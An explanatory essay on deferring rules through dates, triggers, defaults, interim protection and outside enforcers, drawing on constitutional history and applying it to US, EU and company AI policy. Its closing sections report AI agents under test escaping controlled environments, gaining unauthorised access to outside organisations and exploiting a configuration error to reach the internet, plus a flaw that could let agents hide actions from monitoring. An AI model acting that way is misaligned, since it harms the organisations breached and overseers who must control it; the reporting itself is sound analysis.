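A question left open may never be settled. Suppose that negotiating a rule now takes 20 units of resources, with a 30 percent chance of choosing a rule that does 50 units of damage. The expected loss from deciding now is 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35. A later legislature could choose the right rule using only 10 units, but there is a 40 percent chance that it never will, and having no rule would do 100 units of damage. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, so it is better to decide now. If a temporary rule reduces the damage from never settling the question to 20, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, and it is better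 to wait.

On average, postponement doesn't seem to make constitutions fragile. Ginsburg and Dixon found that each topic left to ordinary law was associated with about a 5 percent lower risk that the constitution would be replaced. This might be because stable countries find it easier to trust future parliaments. Ginsburg and Dixon also warn that too much deferral can overload a legislature. By one observer's count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts. Brazilian voters then elected a congress split among many small parties, which didn't do much of this work. Some of it was never done, and some fell to the president and the courts.

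### Five devices and how they break

Five provisions can make a postponed measure more likely to take effect: a fixed date, a trigger, a default that applies if nobody acts, interim protection, and an outside enforcer.

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to check, but it can arrive before people are ready to agree. Iraq's 2005 constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months. Parliament took almost a year to form the committee, and its proposals were still stalled in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote in 2011. A date can also come too late, because people get used to the temporary arrangement. The drafters of Brazil's 1988 constitution promised a vote on the presidential system after five years. The vote was held on time in 1993, and the system's opponents lost.

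A trigger is more useful than a date when nobody knows how long something will take. It can fail if the event never happens, its description is vague, or one side controls it. Wendell Phillips, for example, decided for himself when slavery was over, and kept the Hovey Fund's money away from women's suffrage in the meantime. Even a precise trigger can fail. A hospital that has to give patients a board seat after its software's ten-thousandth scan could replace the software after 9,000 scans and restart the count.

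The default that applies until a decision is made should favour the side that can't force the decision, because delay usually benefits somebody. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties but required a law to set them up, and the legislature never passed it. Ginsburg and Dixon think the lack of parties worsened the gridlock that preceded a coup nine years later. If parties had been free to register under simple provisional rules until the law passed, their opponents would have had to act to stop them.

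Interim protection limits the damage while people wait. Haiti's 1950 constitution let women vote in municipal elections until the legislature passed a wider voting law, which had to include women. But interim protection can make a delay comfortable enough that it never ends, or turn out to be too weak. A hospital that promises a radiologist will look at every scan within four hours may quietly extend this to eight when staff are short.

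An outside enforcer, such as a court, can order the responsible people to act, but it may be unwilling to. India's constitution directs the state to try to give all citizens a single code of family law. In 1994 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition to enforce this because it considered the matter one for the legislature. Courts may have good reasons for caution. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that some of the most successful constitutional courts, including those in Germany and Colombia, have put off decisions themselves. They also discuss the risk that this only delays an inevitable conflict.

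### What kept the promise of a Bill of Rights

The promise behind the US Bill of Rights had no date, trigger or guarantee. In 1788, supporters of the new Constitution, known as Federalists, won over doubters in Massachusetts and several other states by agreeing to consider amendments once the new government was running, but they named no one to enforce the agreement. Federalists had large majorities in both houses when the first Congress met in 1789, and Teaching American History's *Rep. Madison Argues for a Bill of Rights* notes that some House members wanted to postpone the amendments again.

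James Madison, a Federalist from Virginia, wouldn't let the House postpone a bill of rights. He had never thought one essential, but during a hard election against James Monroe that winter, he had promised voters he would support amendments. In his *Speech in Congress* of 8 June 1789, he asked the House to spend even one day on the subject, to show the public that it wasn't ignoring their wishes. Many citizens were dissatisfied, he said, and two of the thirteen states, North Carolina and Rhode Island, were still outside the Union.

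After ratification, the opponents could also still threaten to seek a second convention. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the state legislatures can force Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, and Virginia and New York had already asked for one. Milestone Documents' *Speech to the House of Representatives Proposing a Bill of Rights* explains that Madison feared a second convention could undo some of the work of the first. It is hard to know how much this threat mattered, because few other states had joined the call. His promise to his own voters may have mattered more.

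The Federalists also gave up little by keeping the promise. Madison proposed protections for rights, to which he knew of no serious objection, and refused to open "a re-consideration of the whole structure of the government". Opponents who wanted to limit the federal power to tax got no such limit. The Federalists had made the promise and also decided what it meant. The hospital director could do the same by offering patients a seat without a vote.

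According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day* (2023), the House approved 17 constitutional amendments, the Senate reduced them to 12, and the states ratified ten by December 1791. The states did not ratify another of the twelve, which stops members of Congress from raising their own pay before the next election, until 1992. They could still do so because Congress had set no deadline.

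The Bill of Rights therefore supports trusting a vague promise only in fairly special circumstances. The people waiting for it could vote and had allies in state governments, and the people in power still wanted their support.

### South Africa's 34 principles

In the early 1990s, South Africa's negotiators disagreed about who should write the constitution that would replace white minority rule. The government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power but wanted a hand in designing the new system of government. The liberation movements said that only elected representatives could write a constitution. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes the compromise. The negotiators would agree on an interim constitution and 34 principles, and voters would then elect an assembly to write a final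 constitution that followed the principles.

The agreement used all five devices. The assembly had a two-year deadline. Until it finished, the interim constitution protected basic rights and a coalition governed the country. If the text failed to get a two-thirds majority, a referendum and eventually a new election could follow. The trigger for the final constitution was a certificate that every provision complied with the principles. Only the new Constitutional Court, the outside enforcer, could issue that certificate.

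About 86 percent of the assembly's members voted for the text on 8 May 1996. The Court then invited objections from anyone, received them from five political parties and 84 private parties, and held nine days of hearings. On 6 September it refused to certify the text. Among other faults, the text left the bill of rights too easy to amend and gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution.

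The judges refused to certify the text, though it would have been easy to approve because almost everyone in the assembly had voted for it. Their refusal helped people outside that majority, such as the Inkatha Freedom Party, which wanted strong provinces and had stayed away from the drafting. The government had little reason to defy the Court, because the judges said the faults should be no great obstacle to producing a text that complied. The assembly passed a revised version in October, and the Court certified it on 4 December.

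The outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the Court had demanded something the African National Congress (ANC) couldn't accept. The ANC had slightly less than two-thirds of the assembly's seats, so it needed other parties' votes with or without a court. Once the Court had certified the constitution, no court could reopen the question of whether it followed the principles, even if the judges later realised they had made a mistake.

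Black South Africans who had lost their land got a much weaker guarantee. The final constitution requires the state to take reasonable measures to give citizens fair access to land, but leaves the method to later laws. Ginsburg and Dixon consider this sensible because a hasty reform could have threatened the country's food supply and exports, and because later ministers could change the programme as they learned more. The constitution contained no timetable that anyone could enforce, but the government set itself a target of transferring 30 percent of white-owned farmland by 1999. It then moved the date to 2014 and missed that too.

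### The slave trade and the date that Congress kept

In 1787 the delegates writing the US Constitution agreed that Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808. In return, as Ginsburg and Dixon describe, Southern delegates let Congress regulate trade by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. Some historians think these delegates expected the population to grow fastest in the Southwest, which would have given the South control of Congress by 1808, but the Northwest's population grew faster.

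Congress passed a ban on importing enslaved people in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The Constitution didn't require a ban, and the date worked largely because powerful people wanted one by then. Every state except South Carolina had already banned the imports itself, and some slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland stood to gain because they could sell people to the Deep South at higher prices once imports from Africa stopped.

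But slavery grew, although many of the Constitution's framers had expected it to fade away. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790, about 1.2 million in 1810 and almost 4 million in 1860. Most of the increase came from births, since the children of enslaved women were enslaved too. A domestic slave trade replaced the Atlantic one. The delay also did great harm, as traders brought around 40,000 captives to South Carolina between 1804 and 1807.

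Enslaved people wanted to be free, and nobody had asked them whether ending slave imports in twenty years would be an acceptable start. An agreement can be carried out on time and still leave out most of what the affected people needed. Anyone offered a date should first check whether the promised measure would meet their claim.

### Which trigger for which AI policy

Sarma and colleagues tie security rules to what a model can do, so they want people with the necessary access and skill to test it before release. They also want testers to consider whether an ability makes much difference in practice, for example by giving hackers an advantage over network defenders. Some company safety frameworks already use such triggers.

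They think support for research and for training specialists should not depend on a trigger, because stopping and starting wastes years of work. Help for workers can wait for visible job losses, but preparation must begin earlier because retraining places, money for higher unemployment benefits, and benefits that people keep when they change employers all take years to set up.

Suppose a government needs three years to build a new benefit system, and job losses take six months to show up in official statistics. If it waits for those statistics before it starts building, the first people laid off will wait three and a half years. If it builds the system now and postpones only the payments, they might wait six months, but taxpayers will have paid for a system they may not need.

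In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This trigger is simple, public and hard to manipulate, but it seems to have given a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose while the American economy kept growing.

A trigger based on the national unemployment rate could miss job losses from AI. If 200,000 American translators and call-centre workers lost their jobs, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. A trigger based on employment in particular occupations would catch these losses sooner, but officials would have to decide which occupations to watch.

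For capabilities, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such events trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single event changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

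That is a good argument against writing a permanent ban today that takes effect when a model reaches some test score. It is less convincing against automatic responses in general, because if a trigger only starts a discussion, that discussion can end like Iraq's constitutional review. A trigger could instead start a temporary measure. For example, if a model passes a threshold for helping with cyberattacks, the developer might have to delay its release for 60 days while outside testers examine it. The delay would end automatically unless the regulator found a reason to extend it, so a badly chosen threshold would do limited harm.

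### Who decides that a trigger has been met

The developer usually knows first when a trigger has been met, but it also has the most to lose from saying so. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track how much of their own research AI is doing, but expect each company to hesitate to publish these figures on its own because competitors and regulators would see them. They therefore suggest common standards for measuring and sharing the figures, and want governments and charities to fund outside organisations to test what the models can do.

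Common standards matter because a trigger can sound precise and still be ambiguous. For example, a trigger might apply once a laboratory has automated more than half of its research. If an AI system now does 90 of the researchers' 100 tasks, but those 90 used to take only 30 percent of their time, the laboratory has passed the threshold measured by tasks but not by time. Its managers could honestly say either that it had passed or that it hadn't, and would probably prefer whichever answer let them continue. Whoever writes the trigger has to specify beforehand which measure applies.

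Some judgement will remain. The South African judges found it hardest to decide whether the provinces had lost "substantially" more power than the principles allowed, and admitted that their assessment was partly subjective. But they heard both sides in public, explained their reasons at length, and did not owe their appointments to the assembly whose work they were judging. An AI regulator could copy these features more easily than find a test that requires no judgement.

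Using several testers helps, but then somebody has to choose how many must agree. Suppose three testers each recognise a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly raise the alarm over a harmless one 10 percent of the time:

| The measure starts if | Chance that a dangerous model sets it off | Chance that a harmless model sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tester raises the alarm | 99.2 percent | 27.1 percent |
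| Two of the three do | 89.6 percent | 2.8 percent |
| All three do | 51.2 percent | 0.1 percent |

One tester's alarm might be enough for a 60-day delay, but a long ban should probably require alarms from two. If a developer insists on unanimity, the rule would miss almost half of the dangerous models, assuming the testers don't share blind spots.

The tests also have to be frequent enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that annual assessments will be too slow if AI changes a lot within the next few years. If tests are run only each January, a model that becomes dangerous in February could go unnoticed for eleven months.

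Finally, the people who are waiting need a way to raise the question of whether a trigger has been met. A regulator that is short of staff or wants to avoid a fight with a large company may never check. A union, for example, could have the right to submit evidence that employers are replacing its members with AI and to receive a written answer within two months. The regulator could still reject the claim, but it would have to explain why the workers should keep waiting.

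## Postponed AI rules in the United States, Europe and AI companies

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states while the United States was racing China. Congress had no national AI law to replace the state ones, and the moratorium didn't require it to write one. People harmed by AI could have had only the protection of older laws for those ten years. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

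Supporters of overriding state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, rejects the comparison because the tax law covered one well-defined activity and had an end date. Congress passed the ban in 1998 for three years, but kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

### An executive order instead of a law

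Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting a new version of the preemption proposal that November. Congress didn't adopt it, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and that it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had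 no authority to override state law.

The White House wants states to wait for Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", but it has not said when they could stop waiting. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to try again to pass such a bill in 2027. Utah's residents will have gone at least a year without the safeguards in the bill, and Congress has not passed a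 federal equivalent.

### Colorado's law, delayed and then replaced

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI used for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on the changes, so in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026.

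The original law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Someone who favours waiting could call this a success, because the delay let legislators drop a law that even the governor disliked. But it also gave opponents two more years to campaign and sue, and it is hard to say how much legislators were correcting mistakes and how much they were giving in to pressure.

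Civil rights law still applied in the meantime, but it offered less help to a woman rejected by hiring software, since she might not have known that software was involved. The new law should help her find that out, though it is less likely to catch a problem with the software before she applies, which was the purpose of the assessments.

### The three-year clause

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to plan for serious risks before releasing a new model and would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, it would bar states for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the clause, from regulating how companies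 develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

This was a much better offer than the moratorium because it was shorter and narrower and came with federal duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

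The federal duties, which included audits twice a year, were temporary too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the two sections imposing them would expire after three years. If both periods ended together and Congress did nothing, companies would face state laws again and safety groups would lose the federal audits. That is a sensible default, because it gives each side a reason to negotiate. But Congress could renew the limit on states in an urgent budget bill and let the audits lapse.

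In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court against other state measures. That is a real risk because the line between developing a model and using it is unclear. If a state required employers to use only hiring software tested for bias, a supplier could argue that the rule governs development, because the developer would have to do the testing. The state might win, but the lawsuit could take up much of the three years.

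*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the draft was split into 11 bills because the package would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These limits target state safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives no end date for the limits, although people often attach the three-year clause to this bill. The July bill therefore restricts fewer kinds of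 state law than the June draft but might restrict them permanently.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. California's law doesn't give the state this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless he made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which he would have to justify the order. The expiry dates might make a cautious official more willing to use the power.

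The new official in charge of the system would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and the rules for licensing auditors. The summary includes no fallback if the official misses that deadline. If the limits on states started as soon as the president signed the bill, California might lose the power to enforce its safety law before the federal replacement was ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule applied.

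### One national rule, or fifty

The industry's best argument is that a company selling the same product across the country can face contradictory duties. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, which may withdraw from a state.

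CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

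Concern for small businesses is a good reason to harmonise rules on age checks or chatbots, but not to override state laws on catastrophic risk. Those laws mostly apply to very large companies, which can afford to comply with three of them. The FRONTIER Act itself would require a developer to hire an outside organisation for continuous assessment only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

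Fiefia replied for the states at the same debate. He said they had acted because Congress hadn't, and that states could try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He particularly criticized the three-year clause, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the FRONTIER Act covers. So Fiefia and Schruers may disagree more about what should protect people until Congress acts than about who should eventually regulate the largest developers.

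### A floor and a new Congress

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed a different arrangement called floor preemption, in which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. States would then not need to wait for Congress, because a federal law could only add protection.

Courts would still have to decide which laws were stronger. For example, a federal law might require companies with revenue above $50 million to report incidents within 15 days, while a state law requires reports within three days, but only from companies with revenue above $500 million. The state law would be stronger for the largest companies but wouldn't cover those with revenue between $50 million and $500 million. The bill could avoid this problem by applying both laws, so that each company has to meet the stricter deadline that applies to it.

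A floor also gives the industry much less of what it wanted, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Overriding state laws was a large part of what made federal audits acceptable to businesses and many Republicans. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

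The midterm elections on 3 November made Trahan's version more likely to pass the House, where Democrats won at least 259 seats. They have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will still need Republican votes for most bills. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Even so, some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take work from their own committees.

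At the debate in December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, though Schruers expected some progress. The political transition will begin in January without the national law that people were told to wait for. State governments may act first, since Democrats won full control of six more, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

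### Europe's missing standards

The European Union postponed the rules in its 2024 AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. A law called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

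The European Commission gave practical reasons for proposing the delay in November 2025: the technical standards weren't finished, and many countries hadn't yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and the standards are supposed to help a company show that its system meets that requirement. Without them, a small supplier would have had to pay lawyers to guess what level was appropriate.

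The Commission first proposed that the rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or twelve months after for regulated products. The 2027 and 2028 dates were only the latest the rules could start. Parliament and the member states made them the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but people couldn't get the protection earlier even if the standards were ready.

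There was still a decent argument against having the rules take effect when the standards were finished. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards represented companies or consultancies. Those members would have had little reason to finish the standards quickly.

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which also included changes to privacy law. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency.

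That would have been a sensible compromise, because missing standards justify only part of the delay. The high-risk rules also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. Employers don't need a technical standard to do this, but the Omnibus postponed the duty along with the accuracy tests.

The rules may never cover some systems. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the supplier later changes the design significantly. An employer who buys hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years outside the rules. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The sixteen-month delay lets suppliers bring more products under the exemption and gives them a reason to sell before the rules apply.

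People in Europe have more interim protection than Americans would have had under the moratorium. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, and the AI Act's bans on practices such as reading employees' emotions at work have been in force since February 2025. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026.

The last-minute change may also make suppliers less likely to believe the next deadline, in 2027. A supplier that had spent a year preparing for August 2026 got no reward for it, while a competitor that had done nothing got sixteen more months.

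### Company thresholds and Anthropic's pledge

AI companies also postpone some of their own safeguards. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and require stronger protection once a model reaches a certain level. This saves money while models are weak, but the company has to notice in time that a model has reached that level and be willing to act.

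AI companies have sometimes tightened safeguards before they were sure a model had reached a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the rules for its unreleased Astra model on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability. When tests can't give a clear answer, acting as if the threshold has been met is a good approach.

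Stopping development altogether is a much bigger sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the familiar argument that its competitors would keep going if it paused.

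Changing the policy openly was more honest than keeping a promise the company no longer meant to honour. But the new condition removes the pause where it may matter most, because if two companies are level and each will stop only when well ahead, neither will stop. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a milder exception that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and would announce the change.

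### The pauses of 2026

The companies had reason to stop only months later. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April.

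Both companies then paused part of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
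| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept a substantial safety tax, at least for a while.

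OpenAI's threshold for its strictest protections didn't prevent the July incident, in which agents caused harm during a test. The framework OpenAI published in 2025 required safeguards before release for models rated High, the second-highest level, and also during development for models rated Critical, the highest. In July OpenAI hadn't yet rated any model Critical. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

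This is a problem for any trigger based on a model's abilities. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, which can be dangerous if the test environment is weak. They therefore need precautions in place before running the test that is supposed to show whether those precautions are needed.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules have a better default. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

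Despite the summer's repairs, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after sending teams of agents to attack its defences and fixing the weaknesses they found. The company announced this three weeks later, on 23 October.

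Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

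On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this rigour a goal and said it was still writing the framework.

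For now, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would look like. The restriction favours the public because it stays in place if nobody acts, but OpenAI set the condition for lifting it and will also judge when it has met that condition.

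The pauses are encouraging evidence that companies will stop for days or weeks after an embarrassing accident. Anthropic paused within months of dropping its pledge, so a short pause didn't require a formal promise. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a test result, with no accident in the news and a rival catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down in the same summer, so neither had to fall far behind the other.

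Other people bore much of the risk while the companies decided when to act. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's safety law requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, but the state can't order them to stop training. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would let the federal government do so through emergency orders.
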